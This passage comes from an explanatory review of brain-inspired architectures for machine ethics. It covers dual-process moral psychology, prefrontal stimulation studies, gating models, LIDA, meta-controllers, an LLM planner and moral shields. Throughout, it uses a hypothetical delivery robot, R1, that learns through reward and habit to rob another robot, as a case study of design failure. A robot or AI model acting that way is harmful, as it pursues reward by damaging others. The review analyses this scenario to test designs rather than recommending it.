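VirtuosA's executive centre works in a similar way, by raising the activation of an idea it selects, which then competes with the others. But it strengthens only one idea at a time, whereas Miller and Cohen's goal is more like a rule. The goal "name the ink" strengthens a whole pathway, so it helps with any word in any colour, including combinations the person has never seen. In VirtuosA, the selected idea also prompts the other modules once it has attention, but a general goal such as "be kind" would help only if another module could turn it into something to do.

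Researchers disagree about whether the brain also has a direct brake on movement. The right inferior frontal cortex, on the lower side of the frontal lobe, is often active when people are signaled to withhold a movement they have prepared. O'Reilly and colleagues point to an experiment in which the area was equally active when people were signaled to press the button twice. They take this as evidence that the area monitors for important signals instead of stopping movement. Researchers who consider it a brake reply that activity there always interrupts movement in some way.

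VirtuosA has no way to inhibit ideas, which causes a problem when the right thing to do is nothing. If a technician has switched R2 off and has a hand in its gripper, R1's executive centre cannot suppress the idea of restarting R2. It has to generate the idea of waiting and make that idea the strongest.

### Dilemmas in the scanner

Dual-process theory gives executive control a specific role in moral judgement. In 2001 Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned two groups of nine people while they considered 60 dilemmas. Some were "personal", such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, and others were "impersonal", such as diverting the trolley. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, including the medial frontal cortex, and less in areas linked to working memory. People who approved of a harmful personal act also took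 longer to answer than people who rejected it.

Greene's team concluded that the thought of pushing someone sets off an automatic emotional response against it, and that people need slower, controlled reasoning to approve of it. Later experiments supported this. In 2004 the team found more activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex when people accepted a harmful act for the greater good in difficult personal dilemmas. In 2008 they had people watch for a particular digit while answering, and the distraction slowed approvals but not refusals.

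The original evidence has not held up well. In 2009 Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the response times and found that the difference came from a few scenarios that almost everyone rejected quickly, and that it disappeared when these were removed. The brain scans also support the theory only by reverse inference.

Guy Kahane and colleagues raised a different objection in 2012. In the footbridge case, the intuitive answer follows a rule against killing. They added dilemmas in which the intuitive answer had the best consequences, such as lying to prevent serious harm. Brain activity depended more on whether an answer was intuitive than on which kind of moral theory would support it. So people may need controlled thought for any answer that goes against their first reaction.

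It is also unclear when the controlled process starts. In a serial version of the theory, people who refuse to push the man never weigh the numbers. In a parallel version, both processes run from the beginning. Michał Białek and Wim De Neys found that people who refuse are less confident when refusing leads to more deaths, which suggests that they notice the case for pushing. VirtuosA is closer to the parallel version, because its emotion centre tags ideas while its other modules keep generating them.

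Brain stimulation can test whether the lateral prefrontal cortex is necessary for approving sacrifices in moral dilemmas, but the results conflict. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* lists an experiment by Jeurissen and colleagues in which three magnetic pulses to the right lateral prefrontal cortex, 2.5 seconds into a decision, reduced approval of sacrifices in personal dilemmas, which fits Greene's theory. But when Sébastien Tassy and colleagues disrupted the same area before people answered, in a 2012 study, approval rose. They suggested that the area also integrates emotional information.

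### Stimulation, fairness and honesty

In 2006 Daria Knoch and colleagues studied 52 men playing the Ultimatum Game for real money. The men could accept an offer or refuse it and get nothing. Before the game, the researchers applied 15 minutes of slow magnetic pulses, which reduce activity, to the right or left lateral prefrontal cortex, or gave a sham treatment. The lowest offer was 4 Swiss francs out of 20.

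| Treatment | Responders' acceptance of the lowest offer |
|---|---|
| Right side disrupted | 45% |
| Left side disrupted | 15% |
| Sham | 9% |

The men whose right prefrontal cortex was disrupted by stimulation still rated the low offers as very unfair. They knew what was fair but were less likely to give up money for fairness. Stimulation made no significant difference when a computer had chosen the offer at random, so it did not simply make the men greedier.

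Knoch's team concluded that the right lateral prefrontal cortex helps people override self-interest and act on a sense of fairness. But patients with ventromedial damage refuse unfair offers more often, which researchers have attributed to poorly controlled anger. Refusal is therefore treated as a sign of good control in one study and poor control in the other. Both explanations could be right, because people can refuse out of principle or anger, but the choice alone does not show which.

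In 2017 Michel Maréchal and colleagues tested honesty by asking 145 people to roll a die in private and report the results, some of which earned money. An honest group would have reported winning rolls about half the time. People given sham stimulation reported them about 68% of the time, which implies they lied about roughly 36% of their losing rolls. A weak current intended to make the right lateral prefrontal cortex more excitable reduced reported wins to about 58%, which implies lies about roughly 16% of losing rolls. The current did not significantly change people's moral beliefs about cheating or their general interest in money.

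In a follow-up with 156 people, the current reduced cheating when the cheat kept the money, but not when it went to somebody else. Maréchal's team concluded that the current affected how people resolve a conflict between honesty and self-interest. This result is strong for a study of this kind, but other experiments have produced less clear results. *Does Gender Make a Difference in Deception?* also found that current over this area affected how often people chose honestly, but the effect did not differ significantly between trials where lying paid and trials where it did not.

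*Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* describes earlier research on how electrical stimulation of the prefrontal cortex affects lying as scarce, with contradictory results and negligible effects. In one related experiment it cites, magnetic disruption of a nearby area changed neither the speed nor the accuracy of people's lies. But the researchers told people when to lie, so they tested whether the area helps people carry out a lie, whereas Maréchal's team tested whether people chose to tell one.

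*Cultivating conscience* repeats a general warning that these experiments have mostly used contrived situations, so it is hard to know what they imply for everyday conduct. A robot designer can learn from them that control sometimes helps people who already accept a norm to behave morally, though the stimulation did not teach anyone that cheating was wrong.

### Control in the service of any goal

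Executive control seems to help people override their usual behavior, whether honest or dishonest, rather than serve morality in particular. In 2020, Sebastian Speer and colleagues scanned people who could cheat for money in a game of spotting differences between pictures. More activity in areas linked to control was associated with honest choices in people who usually cheated, but with cheating in people who were usually honest. Strengthening control may therefore not make everyone behave better.

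This fits an earlier result. In 2009, Greene and Joseph Paxton let people predict coin tosses and then report privately whether they had been right. People whose reports looked honest showed no extra activity in control areas when they turned down a chance to cheat, so honesty seems to have taken them little effort. People whose reports looked dishonest showed extra activity, even when they admitted a wrong prediction.

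Both results support Crook and Corneli's emphasis on character, since reliably honest people may not have to fight temptation each time. They also mean that a high executive weight is not a moral safeguard. If R1 had a firm habit of kindness and its executive centre adopted the goal of winning a productivity bonus, a high executive weight would help R1 override that habit and rob R2.

### Three modules in one lobe, and values from elsewhere

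VirtuosA's executive, social and thought modules all map to the frontal lobe, which weakens the neuroscientific case for separating them. Damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex often impairs both reasoning and executive control, so the mapping is no reason to expect that R1 could lose either ability and keep the other.

The social module has a different problem, which is that attachment may be just one use of a general system. In O'Reilly and colleagues' account, the orbitofrontal cortex represents outcomes, including those of food and drink, and these may well include a friend's company. *Examining Phronesis Models with Evidence from the Neuroscience of Morality* links moral functioning to three widespread brain networks, only one of which is the executive network. *Phronesis* is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, and the review supports models that treat it as several components working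 together.

A more serious gap is the source of the executive centre's values, which come from outside the module. If they come only from the rewards R1 gained by staying near its mentor, the executive centre has no independent basis for rejecting a rewarding act. If a programmer supplies them instead, the programmer makes the moral judgements when writing the list of values.

Crook and Corneli suggest that R1's executive centre could judge a particular case by checking whether the action would harm another robot in that context. But R1 would learn the signs of harm from its mentor, so it would miss any that the mentor had not pointed out.

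People also get most of their early values from others, as Crook and Corneli note, so an outside source is not a defect in itself. But people sometimes use one value to criticise another. A child whose parents teach fairness may later object to how those parents treat a neighbour. To do the same, VirtuosA's executive centre would need a way to compare and revise its values, which its design does not include.

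### A gate in the basal ganglia

VirtuosA treats habit and executive control as competing modules. Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank's 2006 model, PBWM (prefrontal cortex basal ganglia working memory), suggests that the basal ganglia and the prefrontal cortex exercise control together.

The model starts from a trade-off. A working memory that holds on to information firmly is good at resisting distraction but slow to take in anything new. PBWM solves this with a gate. The prefrontal cortex has several separate slots, and the basal ganglia decide when each slot should change. In simplified form, each slot follows the rule

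m ← gx + (1 − g)m

where m is what the slot holds, x is the new information and g is the state of the gate. When "Go" neurons in the simulated striatum win, g is 1 and the new information replaces the old. When "NoGo" neurons win, g is 0 and the slot keeps what it has.

O'Reilly and Frank tested the model on a task with a stream of digits and letters. If the last digit was 1, the model had to respond whenever an X followed an A. If the last digit was 2, it had to respond whenever a Y followed a B. The model needs one memory slot that keeps the digit through many letters and another that changes with almost every letter. It learns when to open the gate to each slot without explicit instruction, using reward prediction errors to strengthen gating choices that lead to correct answers.

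The basal ganglia help decide which goal the prefrontal cortex holds, and they learn this from reward, much as they learn movements. This makes it hard to separate habit from control. O'Reilly and colleagues therefore prefer to contrast loops that each include part of the cortex and part of the basal ganglia. A loop through the motor areas and the outer striatum supports habits, while loops through the prefrontal cortex support planning and the choice of goals.

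Damage would affect the two designs differently. If a programmer switched off VirtuosA's habit centre, the executive centre could still propose new goals and give them attention. Switching off the striatum in PBWM would prevent the prefrontal slots from changing, leaving the robot with an old goal or none at all.

A PBWM-style gate would give R1 good executive control, but it would not solve R1's moral problem either. Because robbery leads to reward, the gate would learn to let in the goal of robbing R2 when R2 comes past with a load, and then to protect that goal from distractions until R1 had made the delivery.

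O'Reilly and Frank suggested that the slots in PBWM correspond to "stripes", anatomical divisions of the prefrontal cortex. O'Reilly and colleagues now say it is unclear whether the connections through the basal ganglia are orderly enough to control separate stripes. Prefrontal neurons tend to change their activity abruptly, as they would if a gate controlled them. To test whether the basal ganglia cause those changes, the team proposes switching neurons on and off with light.

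### Cervantes's model: four influences on one choice

Several designers have built working programs with some kind of executive control. The 2016 version of Cervantes's model is one of the few made for ethical decisions. It tries to imitate the brain mechanisms behind such decisions. For each option, it combines the agent's preferences, its good and bad past experiences, its ethical rules and its current emotional state.

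In one of the model's two test cases, an agent driving a car can stop for a pedestrian or keep going. The agent first evaluates each option with fuzzy rules, which can apply partially. For example, if a pedestrian is "near" to a degree of 0.7, a rule about near pedestrians applies with that strength. The agent also considers experiences the researchers have given it for each option, and its ethical rules, which are also fuzzy. It combines the results into a single signal for each option and chooses the most appropriate one.

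How it combines them matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented scores, that the agent simply averaged the four influences:

| Influence | Stop | Keep going |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Past experience | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Ethical rules | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Emotional state when calm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Average when calm** | **0.55** | **0.50** |
| Emotional state when impatient | 0.4 | 0.8 |
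| **Average when impatient** | **0.525** | **0.575** |

A calm agent would stop for the pedestrian and an impatient one would not, even though both have the same ethical rules. People behave this way too, but few people would want a car to. A designer could have the ethical rules eliminate options before any averaging, but this would make the agent rigid.

The location of the moral content is explicit in Cervantes's model, unlike in VirtuosA. It is in the rules, and partly in the experiences, and the researchers supplied all of these.

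### Shanahan's robot: rehearse before acting

The architecture in Shanahan's *Consciousness, Emotion, and Imagination* (2005) has a simple reactive system that proposes actions. The system's basal ganglia hold each action back until the action's *salience*, or strength, passes a threshold. Meanwhile, a second system simulates what would happen next and raises or lowers the salience accordingly.

The program had almost 40,000 simplified neurons and more than 3 million connections. It controlled a simulated wheeled robot with a camera, in a world that contained a green, a red and a blue cylinder. Shanahan describes one run in detail:

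1. The robot sees the green cylinder. One motor area recommends turning right and another recommends turning left. Turning right has the higher salience, but the veto holds it back.
2. The image of the green cylinder goes out to several areas of simulated cortex. One of them has learned to associate turning right with the sight of the red cylinder, so the robot "imagines" red.
3. The image of the red cylinder activates "punish" neurons in the affective system, which Shanahan models on the amygdala. The salience of turning right falls.
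4. Turning left is now the strongest option. The robot reloads the green image and imagines the result of turning left, which is the blue cylinder.
5. "Reward" neurons become active, the salience of turning left passes the threshold, and the robot turns left.

The episode took 23 cycles, or about 17 seconds, because the simulation and the neural network shared one ordinary computer. Without the veto, the robot would have immediately turned right.

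A design like this could give R1 time to foresee that bumping into R2 will disable it. It would also let R1 test a new action in imagination first, which VirtuosA's description does not clearly provide for. But imagining a disabled R2 would stop R1 only if that image activated its "punish" neurons. Shanahan's robot treats red as bad and blue as good because of learned associations, so a robot whose "reward" neurons responded to a disabled competitor would carry out the robbery more readily after rehearsing it.

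Shanahan also acknowledges that the system explores alternatives only one at a time, ignores large parts of the space of possible plans and can backtrack only crudely. The run with the cylinders only illustrates the mechanism, so it does not show how often rehearsal would improve the robot's choices.

Shanahan's account, like VirtuosA, gives the putamen and the caudate different roles. He places the putamen in the circuit that produces actions and the caudate in the circuit that rehearses them. This gives some support to Crook and Corneli's link between the caudate and thought, although Shanahan links it to imagining consequences rather than to automatic ideas.

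### A planner made of language models

More recent designs use large language models, the programs behind chatbots. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) calls for an "Artificial Prefrontal Cortex" to break goals into parts, manage working memory and choose between tools. It compares language models to patients with prefrontal damage, who can keep their knowledge and fluent speech but fail to carry out multi-step plans. However, similar failures can have different causes in a brain and a program.

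Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023) had already built a similar planner in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*. A journal version, *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025. The Modular Agentic Planner (MAP) uses the same language model in six roles, each with its own instructions and up to three examples.

To solve a problem, the planner's TaskDecomposer first sets an intermediate goal. The Actor proposes possible actions, and the Monitor checks them against the rules and sends back an explanation if one is invalid. The Predictor works out the state that each valid action would lead to. After the planner has looked a few steps ahead, the Evaluator estimates how far each resulting state is from the goal, and the planner takes the action that leads to the closest one. The Orchestrator decides when the planner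 has reached a goal and can move on.

The researchers compared MAP with other ways of using GPT-4, a model from 2023. In the Logistics problems, the planner had to move goods between cities by truck and aeroplane. In Mystery Blocksworld, it had to rearrange blocks, but the objects and actions had misleading names.

| Method | Logistics problems solved | Mystery Blocksworld problems solved |
|---|---|---|
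| GPT-4 alone | 7% | 0.2% |
| Several copies of GPT-4 debating | 16.2% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4 with examples of step-by-step reasoning | 17% | 10.6% |
| MAP | 24% | 27.4% |

On the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, MAP solved nearly seven times as many three-disc problems as GPT-4 alone and made no invalid moves. Removing the Monitor did the most damage, making 31% of moves invalid. Versions without tree search or the TaskDecomposer also solved fewer problems but made no invalid moves. MAP also beat the debating copies of GPT-4, which suggests that different roles help more than extra copies do.

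MAP is expensive to run, and it still failed most of the Logistics and Blocksworld problems. Language models have improved a lot since GPT-4, so these figures do not show how much a current model would gain from the same division of labour.

Mondal and colleagues compare the Monitor to the anterior cingulate cortex, the Predictor and Evaluator to the orbitofrontal cortex, and the TaskDecomposer and Orchestrator to the front of the prefrontal cortex. These are claims about shared function at most, since all six modules are the same network with different instructions. The match for the Monitor is loose, because researchers have linked the anterior cingulate to detecting conflict between responses, while the Monitor checks whether a move is legal. Mondal and colleagues also say they needed a Monitor because language models tend to invent moves and break rules, a good engineering reason that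 does not depend on the brain.

MAP was built for planning, and none of its tests involved a moral choice. Its success supports the idea that separate modules for proposing, checking and predicting can make a system better at reaching a goal. If someone used MAP to plan R1's deliveries, the Monitor would reject a robbery only if the rules it received prohibited robbery. The underlying language model might refuse to help with a theft, but it would do so because of its training, not because the planner resembles a prefrontal cortex.

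## How the modules share control of the robot

The Monitor in Mondal and colleagues' planner can reject a move outright, but most brain-inspired designs have no module with that power. Their modules produce competing proposals, and an arbitration rule decides which module controls behaviour at a given moment. Two robots with identical modules but different arbitration rules could therefore behave differently when stealing would bring a reward.

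### Four ways to settle a disagreement

Suppose R1 meets R2 carrying a load. R1's habit and reward modules favour a robbery, and some other part of the robot opposes it.

| Scheme | How it works | When R1 robs R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted competition | Every idea has a strength, and the strongest idea leads to action | When the robbery is stronger than every alternative |
| Broadcast | One idea at a time goes out to all modules, which can respond with objections or alternatives | When objections fade or arrive too late |
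| Expert selection | A controller picks one of several learners, and that learner chooses the action | When the learner in charge expects robbery to pay best |
| Veto | A filter removes forbidden actions before the robot chooses | When no rule covers the robbery, or a higher-ranking rule requires it |

VirtuosA uses weighted competition, so a strong enough habit can outweigh an objection to serious harm.

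Designers can also combine schemes. Shanahan's robot uses both broadcast and a veto, but the veto only delays an action until the action is salient enough. A filter that removes forbidden actions would instead block a robbery no matter how salient it became.

### LIDA's cycle and its feelings

LIDA follows global workspace theory, the psychologist Bernard Baars's account of consciousness. In this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel, and one item at a time wins a competition and becomes available to all of them. Wallach and colleagues describe a cycle with five main steps:

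1. The agent senses its surroundings and its own internal state, and recognises objects, situations and feelings.
2. It combines these with relevant memories into a model of the current situation.
3. Small programs called attention codelets each pick out part of the model, and these parts compete for attention.
4. The winning part goes out to every module.
5. The broadcast activates stored action templates that fit the situation, and the agent selects one.

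Feelings are LIDA's only source of motivation. Each feeling is always positive or always negative, and its activation represents its intensity. An agent can therefore represent fear and excitement at the same time, which it could not do with a single score like VirtuosA's.

During the cycle, feelings strengthen the part of the model they belong to, which makes that part more likely to win attention. They also strengthen action templates that include the same feeling. If R1 had a feeling of distress linked to broken robots, that feeling could draw R1's attention to R2's breakdown during an urgent delivery and make a repair more likely.

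### A debate with a timer

LIDA makes harder decisions through a debate that takes many cycles. Wallach and colleagues adapt an idea from William James, who described deliberate choice as a contest between proposals and objections. Their example is an employee who feels an urge to copy Photoshop from work onto a home computer.

An attention codelet called a proposer brings the idea of copying the software to attention, which starts a timer. If the timer runs out without an objection, the agent will normally copy it. But the agent associates copying with stealing, so the proposal also triggers recall of the rule against stealing. An objector then brings to attention the thought that copying would be theft, which stops and resets the timer. A supporter might add that the employer would benefit, which would restart the timer.

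A rule in LIDA only supplies the content of an objection, which has to compete for attention like any other idea.

The debate could go on forever, so the design includes ways to end it. Proposers, objectors and supporters all lose strength each time they reach attention, and the timer gets shorter with each restart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the timer starts at 10 cycles and loses 2 with each restart, and that an objection to robbing R2 always takes 5 cycles to reach attention. The objection arrives in time in the first three rounds, when the timer lasts 10, 8 and 6 cycles. In the fourth round, the timer runs out after 4 cycles and R1 robs R2, although the objection is as valid as before.

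The proposal also weakens, so R1 might lose interest in the robbery before then. Wallach and colleagues expect a strong proposal to outlast weak objections, but if the objections are stronger, they expect the proposal to fade first and the agent to have to find a better plan. They acknowledge that the model is morally neutral, and that an agent could act on strongly reinforced impulses without considering others.

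An agent deliberates in new situations but can select a well-learned action within one cycle, without debate. R1 might debate its first robbery but carry out its fiftieth without any objection reaching attention. Practice can also make a rule automatic, so that the agent immediately recognises a forbidden act and connects it with negative feelings, which stops proposers from suggesting it.

The agent learns by comparing what happened with what it predicted. If R1 predicted only a quick delivery, a smooth robbery would match its prediction and look like a success. R1 could learn something moral from the comparison only if its prediction included the effect on R2.

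### What Franklin's team had built

LIDA's predecessor, IDA, was a working program that found new postings for US sailors. By 2010, parts of LIDA were running and others were only designs. Wallach and colleagues described how the moral debate would work but did not test it. LIDA could not yet represent other people's beliefs and intentions, and it still needed attention codelets for morally relevant information, such as the expression on a person's face. Nobody had implemented the supervising process meant to end debates that went on too long.

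In 2015 Tamas Madl and Franklin outlined how a LIDA-based care robot might make moral decisions in a restricted setting, but they said such architectures were still far from adequate for human-like ethics. In 2020 Ryan McCall, Franklin and colleagues set out a fuller account of motivation through feelings. It ranges from rapid alarms, through attraction and aversion, to deliberation and planning.

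### A controller that picks between two learners

*Toward Self-Aware Robots* (Chatila, Renaudo and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot with two learners, called experts. The goal-directed expert plans with a model, and the habitual expert is model-free. A meta-controller decides which expert chooses the next action.

The group had previously compared this kind of selection with fusion, which merges the two experts' probabilities for each action. Fusion is a poor way to resolve a moral disagreement. If one expert assigns robbing R2 a probability of 0.9 and the other assigns it 0.1, averaging them produces a robot that robs R2 half the time.

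The 2018 version gives each expert a score, V:

V(habitual) = −(12L + 5T)

V(goal-directed) = −(L + 5T)

Here L is the recent average change in what that expert has learned, and T is its recent average computing time. An expert scores well if its knowledge has settled and it is cheap to run. The factor of 12 reflects the different scales of the two learning measures and means that the stored values must settle firmly before the habitual expert takes over. The meta-controller then draws an expert at random, with the probability

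P(habitual) = exp[V(habitual)] / (exp[V(habitual)] + exp[V(goal-directed)])

The table shows how this works with invented numbers, when looking up a value takes 0.01 units of time and planning takes 0.1.

| Stage | L, habitual | L, goal-directed | V, habitual | V, goal-directed | Expert more likely to have control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still learning | 0.10 | 0.05 | −1.25 | −0.55 | Goal-directed, 67% |
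| Both settled | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.50 | Habitual, 61% |

Only the selected expert calculates action values, so choosing the habitual one saves computing time.

Chatila and colleagues tested the method on a wheeled Turtlebot robot in a 7.5 by 3.5 metre arena. Two obstacles divided the arena into three corridors, and the robot received a reward for reaching a goal in the middle one. It distinguished about 30 locations and could move in eight directions from each. The researchers tested each expert alone and both together, with ten runs per condition.

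Planning took about ten times as much computing time as looking up a value. The habitual expert learned faster when it shared control than when it worked alone, mostly because it could learn from trips that the goal-directed expert had planned. But the habitual expert's values settled slowly, so the meta-controller mostly chose the goal-directed expert. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the method saves computing time, although Chatila and colleagues expected the habitual expert to take over eventually.

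A version that Rémi Dromnelle, Mehdi Khamassi and colleagues published in 2023 had better results. Its meta-controller takes into account each expert's uncertainty about which action to take and the amount of computation it needs. The researchers tested it on a real robot that had to navigate as walls and goals moved, and in two simulated tasks involving a person. The combined system earned about as much reward as the model-based planner alone, with less computation. The model-free expert needed about a thousandth as much computation as the planner.

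None of these tasks involved a moral choice, and neither criterion accounts for harm. If robbing R2 earned the most reward, both experts would learn to recommend it, and R1 would steal no matter which expert was in control. The arrangement could help if the site's managers introduced a penalty for theft. The penalty would disturb the habitual expert's stored values and lower its score, so control would tend to pass to the planner, which could quickly switch to honest deliveries.

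### Arbitration in the brain

The idea of choosing between model-based and model-free control comes partly from neuroscience. In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain has both systems, tracks how uncertain each system's predictions are, and gives control to the more certain one.

Their theory explains why practice can turn a goal-directed action into a habit. Model-based learning makes good use of limited experience, so it is more reliable at first. But predicting a long chain of events introduces errors that practice does not fully remove, whereas stored values keep improving. To use invented numbers, if the uncertainty of a stored value were 1,000 divided by the number of lever presses and the model's uncertainty stayed at 4, the stored value would become more reliable after 250 presses. A rat would then still respond to a change in the food's value after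 100 presses but not after 500, which is the pattern Adams found.

This could be a sensible way to run a brain, but the more often R1 robbed R2, the more certain its stored value for robbery would become, and control would pass to the system that does not evaluate consequences.

Some human evidence supports the theory. In 2014 Sang Wan Lee, Shinsuke Shimojo and John O'Doherty found that activity in the lower lateral prefrontal cortex and at the front of the frontal lobe tracked the reliability of both systems. Changes in the connection with the putamen suggested that these areas might suppress model-free control when the model-based system is more reliable. In 2019 a team that included Lee and O'Doherty applied weak electrical currents over part of this network. Currents meant to increase its activity and currents meant to decrease it shifted the balance between model-based and model-free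 choices in opposite directions. This is stronger evidence than a brain scan can give that the area helps decide which system is in control.

Anne Collins and Jeffrey Cockburn argued in 2020 that dividing learning into these two systems is too simple. Model-based and model-free learning share parts, and dopamine signals that researchers had treated as model-free also reflect knowledge of how a task works. Other processes can also produce similar behaviour. In experiments by Collins and Michael Frank, for example, people learned which key went with each picture, and they needed more repetitions per picture when there were more pictures. A simple model-free learner would update each pairing separately, so the number of pictures should not matter. Working memory explains the result, because it can hold only a few pairings at once.

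If Collins and Cockburn are right, a scan or experiment that places every choice on a scale from model-free to model-based may miss the process that produced the choice. Khamassi's group has shown that a robot with two experts can still work well, but engineers have no strong reason, based on the brain, to limit a robot to two.

### Moral shields

In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) give rules direct control over what a robot may do, without a brain analogy. A reasoning module works out which actions fit the robot's duties, and a moral shield blocks the others. An ordinary reinforcement learner then chooses from the actions that remain.

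In one example, a robot delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water. If the robot bumps into somebody on the bridge, it pushes that person in. The robot has two rules: wait if somebody is on the bridge, and rescue anyone who is drowning.

The shield permits only actions that fit every duty the robot has accepted:

permitted actions = A(wait) ∩ A(rescue)

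Each A is the set of next moves that fit one duty, and ∩ keeps only the moves in both sets. If the way to a drowning person leads across an occupied bridge, the duty to rescue allows only a move down the map, while the duty to wait allows any move except that one. The sets share no moves, so the robot has to set one duty aside. It follows the higher-ranking duty, or picks at random if it has not learned a ranking.

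The robot starts with no rules and learns them from a *moral judge*, which can be a person or a program. When the robot does something wrong, the judge tells it what it should have done and why. The robot then adds the missing rule and ranks it above the rules it had acted on. If R1 had such a shield, it could rob R2 until a judge told it not to. Judges could also contradict each other, for example on whether rescue outranks waiting, and Baum and colleagues leave that problem for later.

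Their paper reports no tests, but Dargasz (2025) built a version for a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. This version handles prohibitions and positive duties differently. To enforce the prohibition on pushing people, a neural network estimates whether each move would push somebody, and the shield blocks moves with an estimate above 0.8. When the duty to rescue applies, a separate network trained for rescuing takes control.

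Dargasz compared this agent with one that learned from a weighted sum of rewards for delivery, rescue and not pushing people. Each agent completed 1,000 test episodes in the same simulated world.

| Result | Reason-based agent | Weighted-reward agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with somebody in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Episodes with a successful rescue | 631 | 874 |
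| Pushes | 44 | 0 |

The reason-based agent pushed people only when its duties conflicted, because its judge had taught it to rank rescue higher. The weighted-reward agent had learned that it could wait a moment for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person in time. It had also learned where one person would fall in and went there to wait. The reason-based agent often finished its delivery before the fall, so it rescued fewer people.

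In this test, the agent with explicit reasons did more harm because its ranking did not account for how long a rescue could wait. The weighted-reward agent benefited from a world where events followed a fixed pattern. Its training method does not apply directly to a world with random events, so the comparison does not show which agent would do better there.

Dargasz tested the reason-based agent with random events, starting every episode with a conflict between its duties. Bumping into someone now caused a fall only half the time. When the drowning person had a 10% chance of dying at each step, the agent made 761 rescues in 1,000 episodes and pushed somebody 456 times. When that chance rose to 30%, it made only 413 rescues and pushed somebody 450 times, because its ranking of the duties stayed the same. Dargasz defends the ranking on the grounds that the judge did not know these probabilities.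 That may excuse the judge, but engineers who could estimate the probabilities should use them.

A shield can also leave a robot stuck. In another simulation, a person permanently blocked one of two bridges. An agent trained without the shield learned to take the blocked bridge because that route was shorter. Once Dargasz switched the shield on, the agent kept trying to enter that bridge and delivered nothing in 1,000 episodes. An agent trained with the shield on used the other bridge and delivered every package.

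The agent and the judge could interpret the same rules differently. The judge expected the agent to stay off an occupied bridge, but the network had learned only to avoid bumping into people. Similarly, the effect of a rule against robbing R2 would depend on what R1's networks recognised as a robbery.

### Predictability, learning and ease of inspection

| Scheme | Predictability | Learning | Ease of inspection |
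|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted competition | Small changes in weight can reverse a choice | Practice strengthens good and bad behaviour alike | Weights are visible but do not give reasons |
| Broadcast | The outcome can depend on timing | The agent learns from whatever wins attention | A log could show each proposal and objection |
| Expert selection | A random draw can change which learner acts | The robot can adapt quickly when rewards change | A log can show which learner acted and why the controller chose it |
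| Veto | High for actions that the rules and sensors cover | A judge can add a rule after one mistake | Rules and rankings are readable, but the networks that apply them are not |

Choosing weights that work in every situation is difficult. For the weighted-reward agent, Dargasz used a method by Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues to calculate how much moral rewards had to count compared with delivery. A weight of 0.53 was enough if the agent always started from the same place. Covering every situation in the simulation required a weight of 3.56, because in one of them the agent was about to deliver its package and had to turn back to rescue somebody.

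The reason-based agent was also easier to update. After changing the environment, Dargasz had to retrain only some of that agent's networks, but had to calculate a new weight for the weighted-reward agent and retrain it completely. An inspector could see which duty the reason-based agent was following, but could judge the weighted-reward agent only by its behaviour and total rewards.

A veto is the safest of the four schemes for an act as clearly wrong as robbing R2, as long as the robot can recognise the act. For duties that depend on how likely or how serious a harm is, the robot also needs a way to weigh outcomes, as the pushes on the bridge show.

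An engineer could add a moral shield to VirtuosA without changing its other modules. The habit centre could still propose a robbery, but the shield would stop R1 from carrying it out. A module's weight grows when the robot acts on its proposals, so the blocked robbery would not increase the habit centre's weight or give R1 more practice at stealing. The engineer would need to run the shield from the start of training, or R1 might keep trying to rob R2 and never make a delivery.

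## Whether a brain-like design makes a robot moral

A moral shield could stop R1 from robbing R2, but it would also stop a robot with no brain-like parts. What those parts add depends on which of three claims the designer wants to make.

| Claim | Meaning | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Good conduct | The robot behaves well | Tests in many situations |
| Human-like processing | The robot reaches its choices by steps like those in people | A match with people's errors as well as their successes |
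| Moral agency | The robot acts for reasons of its own and can deserve praise or blame | An argument about what agency requires |

A cash machine that pays out the correct sum behaves well without human-like processing. R1 behaves badly when it steals out of habit, although the processing that leads it to steal may be quite human-like. Neither example shows whether a machine could be a moral agent.

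### The argument from the human brain

A simple argument connects brain-like design with good conduct:

1. The human brain produces moral behaviour.
2. A robot with software organised like a human brain will behave as people do.
3. So the robot will behave morally.

A brain-like design does not necessarily make a robot moral, because people also lie, steal and enjoy each other's pain. In 2006 Tania Singer and colleagues had 32 volunteers play a money game with two actors, one fair and one unfair. They then scanned the volunteers while the actors received painful shocks. When the unfair actor was in pain, the men showed less activity in areas linked to empathy and more in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. This reward response was stronger in men who wanted revenge more. Lockwood's team found that the ventral striatum also tracks errors when people learn to protect a stranger.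 A faithful copy of the reward system could therefore support spite as well as kindness.

If VirtuosA's mentor steers a robot towards decency, as a good upbringing steers the human brain, then much of the credit for the robot's good conduct would belong to the mentor. A designer who instead copied only the parts of the brain that support good conduct would still need a moral standard to pick them out.

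### Why brain research cannot choose the values

Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, accepts that brain research can explain which processes support which kinds of moral thinking. But concluding from such research that a moral judgement is correct would mean deriving an "ought" from an "is", which David Hume criticised in the eighteenth century.

In studies, patients with ventromedial damage and patients with amygdala damage depart from healthy people's answers in opposite directions, but this does not show whether a robot should divert the trolley. An engineer who copied a healthy brain might get the answers healthy people usually give, but would be assuming that those answers are right.

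Learning from people's behaviour raises the same difficulty. Richter describes a simulation by Wu and Lin in which a robot had to fetch milk by the fastest route but passed crying babies on the way. It learned from human examples to attend to the babies. As Richter points out, this kind of training reinforces whatever behaviour is in the data, whether or not it is justified. If the people had walked past the babies, the robot would presumably have learned to do the same.

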